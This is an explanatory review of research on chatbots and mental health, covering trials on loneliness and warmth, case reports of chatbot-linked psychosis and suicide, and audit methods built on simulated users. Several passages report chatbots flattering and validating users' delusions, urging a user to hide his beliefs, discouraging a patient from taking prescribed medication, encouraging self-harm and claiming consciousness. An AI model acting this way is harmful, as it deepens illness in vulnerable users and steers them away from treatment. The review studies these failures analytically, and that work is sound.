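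In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, as people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Mood also improved slightly more after a conversation with a warm version, by 2.5 points, but this advantage faded too.

After a month, warmth had no detectable effect on mental health. The effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% range −0.05 to 0.05), and the effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges make a large average benefit or harm over that period very unlikely.

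People with a warm version still grew more attached. They were six points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended and six points more interested in finding AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependence, meaning that over the month they liked the AI less but felt sadder about parting from it. They estimate that one more person fits this description for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. This rises to one more in every 11 when people who discussed their emotions with a warm version are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. This dependence is a pattern in questionnaire answers and is much milder than an addiction.

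Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and people found the warmest one off-putting. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. Companies that train chatbots on ratings of single conversations would tend to make them warmer, since people find warmth most appealing in a single conversation.

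Flattery from chatbots may affect how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with a representative sample of Americans. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. Most people who were offered a choice of styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood.

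### Giving up ChatGPT for two weeks

Experiments that ask people to use a chatbot show the effects of taking up a new activity, but tell us less about people who have used one for years. To study existing users, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the method of the Facebook deactivation studies in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and paid some to give up AI assistants for two weeks and others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

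Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who stopped using AI for two weeks than in the comparison group. Those who stopped also reported seeing more people in person and feeling better supported, and they worked about as many hours as the comparison group. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and broader well-being did not change detectably at either point.

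About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so most were not treating it as a friend. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the chatbot replaces small requests for help, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas, and that people lose the contact that comes with them. In written answers, about 8% of those who stopped said they had asked other people for something they would normally have asked an AI for.

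The benefit of stopping ChatGPT use was unrelated to how much time people said they spent with AI each day, though it was larger for those who had had an account longer. If time spent with ChatGPT causes loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most. This is another reason not to treat the correlation between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial as cause and effect.

The result is uncertain. With this many people, an effect of 0.10 is barely distinguishable from zero, and the range is about 0.01 to 0.19. About 86% of the two-week group completed the experiment's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, stopping would look better than it was. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar estimates, but they could only use what the surveys recorded. Participants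 also knew which group they were in, as in the Facebook trials.

### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a short time. In De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, by about as much as after talking to another person. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend* reports that the conversations lasted 15 minutes and that a friendly, empathetic chatbot helped most. One that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. This suggests that people were responding to the conversation itself, not just to taking part in a study.

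De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long version with about 1,100 people, some of whom talked to a companion every day and others did not. The companion's users reported that their loneliness fell by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, according to To Vima. That is a substantial change in how someone feels on a given day. An hour of relief is worth having for someone who is miserable at night, even if it has no effect on the following month.

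Longer-lasting benefits have come from chatbots designed to improve well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app, at several institutions. Participants had to use the app twice a week, and on average they used it three and a half days a week. Their sense of belonging and of closeness to their university improved, while the comparison group's stayed roughly the same.

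The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built and trained for treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about 0.8 standard deviations more in the Therabot group, a large effect and well above the 0.31 in the pooled analysis of chatbot trials.

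Part of Therabot's measured benefit may come from comparing its users with people on a waiting list. People who are waiting receive no attention, have no reason to expect improvement yet and may put off seeking other help, so almost any treatment looks good by comparison. Comparing Therabot with a human therapist or a self-help book would probably show a smaller benefit. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations for safety. The result shows that a carefully built and supervised chatbot can help people with symptoms, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT would help the same people.

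### Following users for a year

No trial has assigned people to use a chatbot for a year, so the longest evidence comes from repeated surveys of the same people. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 of them completed all four surveys.

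Folk and Dunn found links in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness, but each appeared on a different measure. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots therefore comes from the better measure. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

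Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the difference. This fits the idea that companion chatbots displace human company.

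However, the researchers measured current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Chatbot use at the first survey was not directly linked to well-being a year later, and the indirect link, through continued use, was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. More than 60% of the original group did not return and may have fared differently from those who did.

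### Why the results differ

The randomised trials asked different questions, as the table shows.

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant differences in the revised analysis |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant effect on social health or loneliness |
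| University of British Columbia | 296 | 2 weeks | A fellow student, or a journal | No fall in loneliness with the chatbot |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Life as usual | More loneliness, lower life satisfaction |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | A colder chatbot | Emotional health 0.00, social health 0.04 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | One day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 lower after stopping |
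| De Freitas and colleagues | About 1,100 | 1 week | No companion | Loneliness down 16 points out of 100 |
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 | 4 weeks | Waiting list | Depression symptoms about 0.8 lower |

The studies seem to conflict largely because some measured momentary feelings and others measured lasting ones. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness from day to day, while most of the others asked about it after several weeks. The British Columbia students and Kirk and colleagues' participants felt better after a conversation but showed no lasting gain by the end of their trials. A chatbot may help as much as a stranger does over 15 minutes but less over two weeks, because people can become friends with a stranger.

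The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. Therabot's users did better than people who were waiting for help, while the British Columbia study compared its chatbot with a human partner. The waiting list may be the more realistic alternative for someone who has nobody to text, but the human partner is more realistic for a student surrounded by other students.

Participants' needs also differed. Heinz and colleagues chose people with symptoms, who had plenty of room to improve, and gave them a program designed to treat those symptoms. The French participants came from the general population, and many of them may have had no problem in mind to discuss before they read the instructions. People who choose to talk to a chatbot after a bad day might benefit more from it or be more vulnerable to it, and a trial that assigns conversations to everyone can't show which is true.

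The trials leave out some of the users people worry about most. None focused on schoolchildren, and most participants used a chatbot for minutes a day, not hours. The trials were also far too small and too short to measure effects on psychosis or suicide.

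## What is known about psychosis and suicide among chatbot users?

Some people have developed delusions after days or weeks of intense chatbot use, and doctors who read their chat logs found that the chatbot had agreed with the delusions. Families have also linked several suicides to chatbots. Nobody knows how often either happens, or how many of these people would have become ill or died anyway. Most of the evidence comes from case reports, hospital records and accounts that users and families have volunteered. It makes a fairly good case that chatbots can worsen psychosis that has already begun, but a much weaker one that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

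### Østergaard's conjecture

In August 2023, before anyone had verified a case, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in an editorial that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises his argument. Østergaard thought the strain of talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine might set off psychosis in someone predisposed to it, especially if the chatbot also confirmed far-fetched beliefs. His examples were hypothetical, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot.

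Users and relatives then began writing to him about real episodes. In 2025, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he called for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure how talking to a chatbot affects volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity. He said he was "quite certain" that the link was causal, but that his opinion mattered little until researchers had tested it.

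### One woman's two psychotic episodes

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the first detailed clinical accounts. The patient was a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood how language models work, though she had never used a chatbot. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She had no history of psychosis or mania.

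She started using GPT-4o after losing much sleep while on call. At first she used it mostly for everyday tasks, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night asking ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him. It replied that it could never replace him and that nobody could have downloaded his full consciousness. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something."

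A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors gave her antipsychotic medication, her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. She went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which by then used a newer model, GPT-5, that she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first hospital stay, she slept little while travelling by air, and the delusions about her brother returned. She also came to believe that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

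Doctors sometimes stop and restart a drug to check whether it is causing a symptom. Too much else changed before this patient's relapse for it to serve as a similar test of ChatGPT. Before both episodes she was short of sleep and taking a stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis without a chatbot. Before the relapse she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic. Her doctors were still considering bipolar disorder, which could have produced both episodes. From the chat log, Pierre and colleagues could establish that ChatGPT validated her delusion, but not that she would have stayed well without the chatbot. She had already begun to wonder about her brother's digital remains before she asked ChatGPT about them.

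### What hospital records contain

Østergaard's group later looked for cases in the records of one Danish region's psychiatric services. They searched the notes of 53,974 patients seen between September 2022 and June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers read the notes separately.

The notes of 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The others included a few patients each with mania, obsessions, depression or anxiety. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

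The group defined potential harm broadly, including cases in which a chatbot was only the subject of a delusion or a patient had asked one about suicide. So 38 is not a count of people whom chatbots made ill. It could also be far too low, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard called the cases "the tip of the iceberg" and said that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the rise in such notes over time.

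Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, 73 had both a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. In 28 cases, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for something unrelated, such as looking up recipes.

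The team then sorted the 28 patients with harmful use by the role the chatbot seemed to have played. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18, become the focus of the delusion in six, and triggered new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. One case fitted no category. The researchers inferred these roles from clinicians' notes, without chat logs, and nobody has validated the categories clinically.

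Of the 28 patients with harmful use, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those with unrelated AI use and 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no documented use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Age could also explain some of the difference. First episodes tend to occur in young adults, who use chatbots a lot, and the median age of patients with harmful use was nine years lower than that of patients with delusions about AI but no documented use. Staff may also ask more questions during a first episode, when they are still looking for a cause.

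A patient in a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Twenty-five of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode did too. Some of those prescriptions may have been for the episode itself, but 16 of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before.

Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Bergson and colleagues note that this model was known for sycophancy. But the months after the release make up about 57% of the period they searched, and both chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it were growing. So most of the cases would probably have been recorded in those months even if GPT-4o had been no more dangerous than earlier models.

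Vanderbilt's 28 cases amount to 1.3 per 10,000 patients in mental health care. The most comparable Danish figure, which counts only the 11 patients with delusions, is 2.0 per 10,000. The two rates are similar, but both measure how often clinicians learned about a patient's chatbot use and recorded it, not the risk to patients, let alone to ordinary users.

### Reports to the Human Line Project

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) reports clinicians' analysis of 185 accounts that people submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90.

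The clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 people had delusions. Grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, were more common than persecutory ones (58 people versus 35), and 47 people believed that the AI was conscious. The chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 cases. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship, and about one in six mentioned a lost job. Four accounts, all from someone other than the user, described a death by suicide.

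Everyone in this sample had chosen to report harm, so it can't show how common harm is. It is also a poor guide to how often chatbots validate delusions, because the form did not ask every question systematically and people may have left out validation that occurred. The clinicians often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a person had delusions was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

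The accounts are weakest on whether people had a mental illness beforehand. Earlier psychiatric diagnoses appear in 55% of the accounts people wrote about themselves, but in only 9% of those written about someone else. The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the true figure for the people they described is probably higher. The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 45% of all accounts, but their agreement on this was only 0.35.

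Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that the sycophantic GPT-4o update came out in April, that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations that month, and that more people were using chatbots by then. The form also opened in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report recent experiences.

Morrin and colleagues think sycophancy might also explain why grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones, since a chatbot that flatters people would tend to strengthen their sense of being special. But grandiose delusions are typical of mania whatever triggers it, and the clinicians had no diagnoses to show whether people had mania. Many participants in the study of 19 users' chat logs also came from a support group, so some people may appear in both collections.

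### Suicide and self-harm

Cases of suicidal people confiding in chatbots, sometimes without telling anyone else, are well documented. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but not her therapist, parents or best friend. Researchers have also documented harmful chatbot replies. In the study of 19 users' chat logs, some replies encouraged self-harm.

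No one has yet proved that a chatbot's replies caused someone's death. The parents of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, alleged this in lawsuits, and some of the accounts sent to the Human Line Project imply it. A chat log can prove what a chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. For example, without ChatGPT, Rottenberg might have confided in her therapist or in no one.

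The most useful evidence would come from following chatbot users over time and comparing their suicide risk with that of similar people who don't use chatbots. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no study that had done this for young people. They also found none that had measured whether chatbots make young people more or less likely to seek help or treatment. Nearly all the research they reviewed tested chatbots' replies to messages written by researchers.

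It is just as hard to find out how often chatbots help. Some of the Danish patients seemed to benefit from talking to one, and most young Americans who have asked a chatbot for mental health advice say it was helpful. Neither finding shows that a chatbot has prevented a suicide. If a chatbot talks someone out of an attempt, there is no death to investigate, and the person may never mention it to a doctor. Lawsuits and support groups for people who have been harmed will therefore produce more evidence of harm than of help.

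Chatbots often fail to give suicidal users the number of a crisis line, and giving it may not achieve much. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently did not refer users to help. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None of them reported using a crisis line, even though their chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

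Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, where people in crisis exchange text messages with a human, so they have an interest in the comparison with chatbots. They nevertheless acknowledge that, although text services staffed by humans reduce distress in the short term, there is insufficient evidence that these services reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A chatbot that calmed someone for an evening might be doing about as much as researchers have shown a human responder can do. It might also do harm if the person felt well enough to put off treatment.

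### Does the chatbot cause the illness?

Some chatbot users will develop psychosis whether or not chatbots contribute to it. If two in every 10,000 adults develop a first psychosis each year, that would be 200,000 people a year among a billion users, and many of them would have been talking to a chatbot in the weeks before they fell ill. The cases described so far number in the hundreds, so the number of cases can't show that chatbots cause psychosis. Researchers instead have to use the details of the cases to compare four main explanations.

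| Explanation | What it claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The person would have stayed well without the chatbot | Illness in people with no earlier symptoms and no other trigger |
| Worsening | The person was already becoming ill, and the chatbot made it more severe or longer | Symptoms that begin before heavy use and grow as the chatbot agrees |
| Subject matter | The person would have been just as deluded, but about something else | Delusions about AI in people who don't use chatbots |
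| Early symptom | The illness led the person to use the chatbot heavily | Heavy use that begins only after the first symptoms |

Some delusions are about AI. According to *AI in Psychotherapy*, people have long had delusions about radios listening to them, satellites spying on them and implanted chips tracking them, sometimes without ever using the technology they feared. Some delusions now involve recommendation feeds. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt that their phones or social media were reading their thoughts or choosing posts to harass them. 28 of the Vanderbilt patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. A patient's belief that ChatGPT is conscious therefore does not by itself show that ChatGPT made the patient ill.

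Unlike a radio, though, a chatbot can answer its user. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) argues that chatbots differ from earlier technologies because they can help to build a delusion, adding personal detail in the user's own language for as long as the user keeps typing. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares this with folie à deux, a rare condition in which two people come to share a delusion. None of the Vanderbilt patients were placed in the category for delusions written jointly with a chatbot. This is weak evidence against the idea, since a clinician's note would seldom contain enough of the conversation to show joint writing.

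There is also good evidence that some people use chatbots heavily because they are already ill. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He began spending most evenings alone with an AI after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. His chatbot use therefore can't have caused the illness, although it may have made recovery harder.

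A larger study found that frequent chatbot use and early signs of psychosis tend to occur together. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, who completed a questionnaire that screens for these signs. Of those who had used a chatbot, 241 scored high enough to count as at elevated risk. In this group, 22% used a chatbot several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group, and 46% regarded a chatbot as a therapist, compared with 22%. A quarter of the elevated-risk group agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6% of the low-risk group.

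Buck and Maheux surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. The questions about AI also resemble those in the screening questionnaire, and anyone with paranoid thoughts would probably agree with both. But people who had used a chatbot scored almost the same on the screening questionnaire as people who never had (13.9 against 13.1), so simply using one probably doesn't have a large effect on these symptoms in most young adults. Only 106 people had never used one, so the study could easily have missed a small effect, and it provides little evidence about a rare, severe one.

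The evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis is stronger, because case reports describe how it can happen. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT about what he took to be a spiritual awakening. The chatbot told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also affirmed his grandiose beliefs, played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug at first, citing the chatbot's advice.

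Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the illness, and they call the chatbot's contribution speculative. Even if drugs caused the illness, a chatbot that persuades a psychotic patient to refuse treatment can prolong it. The hospital restricted the patient's use of chatbots, and he improved over two weeks. He was also taking medication, sleeping again and no longer using drugs, so it's unclear how much the restriction helped.

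To show that a chatbot caused an illness, researchers need a case in which the person was previously well and had no other obvious trigger. The closest published case involves a Danish student in his twenties. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently encouraged these ideas and urged him to hide them from people who would not understand. He was admitted to hospital in a manic state. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time, although he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed.

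His psychiatrists, who read the whole chat log, agree with him that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. But a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood and can come without warning. He was also under severe strain, with serious illness in his family and a thesis to finish. His symptoms gradually eased in hospital, even though he kept talking to ChatGPT and it continued to confirm his beliefs. So even if the chatbot started the illness, its agreement was not enough to keep it at full strength.

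Other apparently new cases have more obvious medical explanations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. She had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, and some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had also had cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia for a week and arrived at hospital with a mild fever, so her doctors had to consider a physical illness.

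By the Vanderbilt team's classification, cases of amplified existing symptoms outnumbered cases of new illness six to one. That fits the view that chatbots mostly worsen existing psychosis, but the two kinds of case are hard to tell apart. Schizophrenia often begins with months of subtle changes, such as suspicion or withdrawal, that people recognise only afterwards. A patient who seemed well before using a chatbot may already have been in this early stage. Equally, someone with mild symptoms might never have become psychotic without the chatbot, in which case "amplified" would understate its role.

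Au Yeung and colleagues consider whether doctors should recognise a separate diagnosis for psychosis linked to chatbot use. The reported patients usually have delusions without the hallucinations or disordered speech common in schizophrenia, and a formal diagnosis might prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and help researchers count cases consistently. But calling it "AI psychosis" would imply that AI causes the condition, which nobody has proved, and existing diagnoses may already cover these patients, with chatbot use recorded as a contributing factor. Doctors can ask patients what they have been discussing with a chatbot whether or not a separate diagnosis exists.

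More than one of the four explanations can be true of the same patient, and lost sleep shows how hard they are to separate. The woman who searched for her brother spent a sleepless night with ChatGPT before her first admission. If the conversation kept her awake, the lost sleep was part of how the chatbot harmed her. If she was awake because she was already becoming manic, the lost sleep was an early sign of the illness, and perhaps the conversation was too.

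## How can a chatbot be tested for these harms?

In most tests, one language model plays a distressed user, the chatbot answers it for many turns, and another model scores the replies. Scores differ widely between chatbots, and recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic have usually done best. But the tests measure only what a chatbot writes, and nobody has yet shown that people who use a high-scoring chatbot come to less harm.

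### How a simulated test works

A 2026 audit in *Nature Medicine* shows the usual design. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots, using Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. They proceeded in five steps:

1. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as winning agreement with a belief or getting help with a risky plan.
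2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user. Its instructions told it to stay in character and try to draw out an unsafe reply.
3. The conversation ran for up to ten turns, or until the simulated user had provoked a clear failure. The team repeated each pairing of profile and chatbot three times.
4. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each whole conversation against a written set of criteria, called a rubric. The main score ran from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).
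5. Doctors scored a sample of the replies, so that the team could check the automated judge against people.

A simulated user might have the profile of someone with mania who wants help with a risky plan. The user mentions sleeping three hours a night and feeling wonderful, then asks for a resignation letter. A chatbot that writes the letter and praises the user's courage would get a high score for concerning behavior, while one that asks about the lost sleep would get a low score.

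Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst. The other six models tested were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine now have successors, so the ranking is out of date.

The chatbots did worst with simulated psychosis and mania and best with obsessive-compulsive disorder. That last result may be misleading, because ten-turn conversations are too short to show the harm of repeated reassurance. The audit can't show how often real users encounter such failures, because its simulated users were designed to cause them.

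### Tests of suicide risk

In *VERA-MH* (2026), Belli, Bentley and colleagues at Spring Health, a mental health care company, describe a test that covers only suicide risk. A model plays 100 characters in conversations with the chatbot, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. For each conversation, a judge then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept within the proper limits of an AI.

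In May 2026 the team ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They put the cost of testing one company's chatbot at about $220.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier version of the test on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in 90 conversations. The judge never gave the most serious rating for missing signs of risk. But it gave that rating in 45 conversations because the chatbot did not establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, and in 50 because the chatbot did not guide the user properly to human help, for example by leaving out a working crisis line.

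The research that Nix reported in October 2026 found the same gap between spotting distress and referring users to help. Making chatbots better at detecting distress may therefore achieve little unless companies also change how the chatbots respond to it.

### Why single replies mislead

Elaine Shen and colleagues used a simpler design in a March 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They entered 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones into three versions of ChatGPT, according to The Washington Times (2026). Most replies to the ordinary statements were completely appropriate, but all three versions often responded badly to the psychotic ones. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* noted that GPT-5 did better than the free version.

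The study became known for the number in the title of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If a chatbot answered 2% of ordinary statements badly, 26 times as many would be 52%, but if it answered 0.5% badly, 26 times as many would be 13%.

Researchers can easily compare chatbots by sending each one the same single message, and can repeat the message to allow for random variation. One team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. But repeating a single message can't show what a chatbot would write after weeks of conversation. Some single-message tests have also become too easy. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues,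 2026) found that GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and several rivals responded appropriately to nearly all of one set of plainly unsafe requests.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the earlier conversation affects the risk in a chatbot's replies. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The team then gave five models the same test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116. In one message, Lee proposed to stop his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written them.

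GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. When asked about consciousness, it denied being conscious with no history, but with the full history it wrote, "I am an emergent mind". Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky at the first message. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became less risky, challenging the user's delusion and expressing concern more as the history grew. Testing only first messages would therefore have made GPT-4o look safer than it was and missed some of the strengths of the two best models.

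The team tested only one invented history and generated one reply for almost every combination, so the exact scores are uncertain. The models are also outdated, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026 and the other four have successors.

### Following the whole conversation

Judging a chatbot by its final reply can be misleading, even in a long test. Suppose a judge gives one chatbot's four replies concern scores of 2, 2, 3 and 8, and another's 8, 6, 3 and 2. The second chatbot looks safer if only the last reply counts, but it began by endorsing a delusion, and a real user might have left before its replies improved. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) adds that each reply may look harmless on its own while the whole conversation shows someone becoming psychotic.

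Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore also scored each turn. They found four common patterns: conversations that stayed safe, ones that worsened gradually, ones that went wrong almost at once, and ones that went wrong but recovered. Concern rose fastest with simulated mania and psychosis.

They then tested whether an early mistake causes later ones. In 518 conversations, they replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer version, let the conversation continue, and compared it with a continuation from the original reply. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower after the safer version, and the benefit did not clearly fade. The gain is small on a ten-point scale, but it came from changing one message. The result supports the finding from real chat logs that one bad reply makes others more likely.

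### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on real conversations instead of simulated ones. They took 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. At each user message, they gave the model the real conversation so far and scored its next reply. They then discarded that reply and continued from the original transcript.

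The table shows the percentage of replies that contained each kind of behaviour. The researchers chose the stretches of conversation because the behaviour they were measuring had occurred there, so the percentages are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

| Model | Delusional content | Helping or encouraging harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% | 11.6% |
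| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 0.0% |

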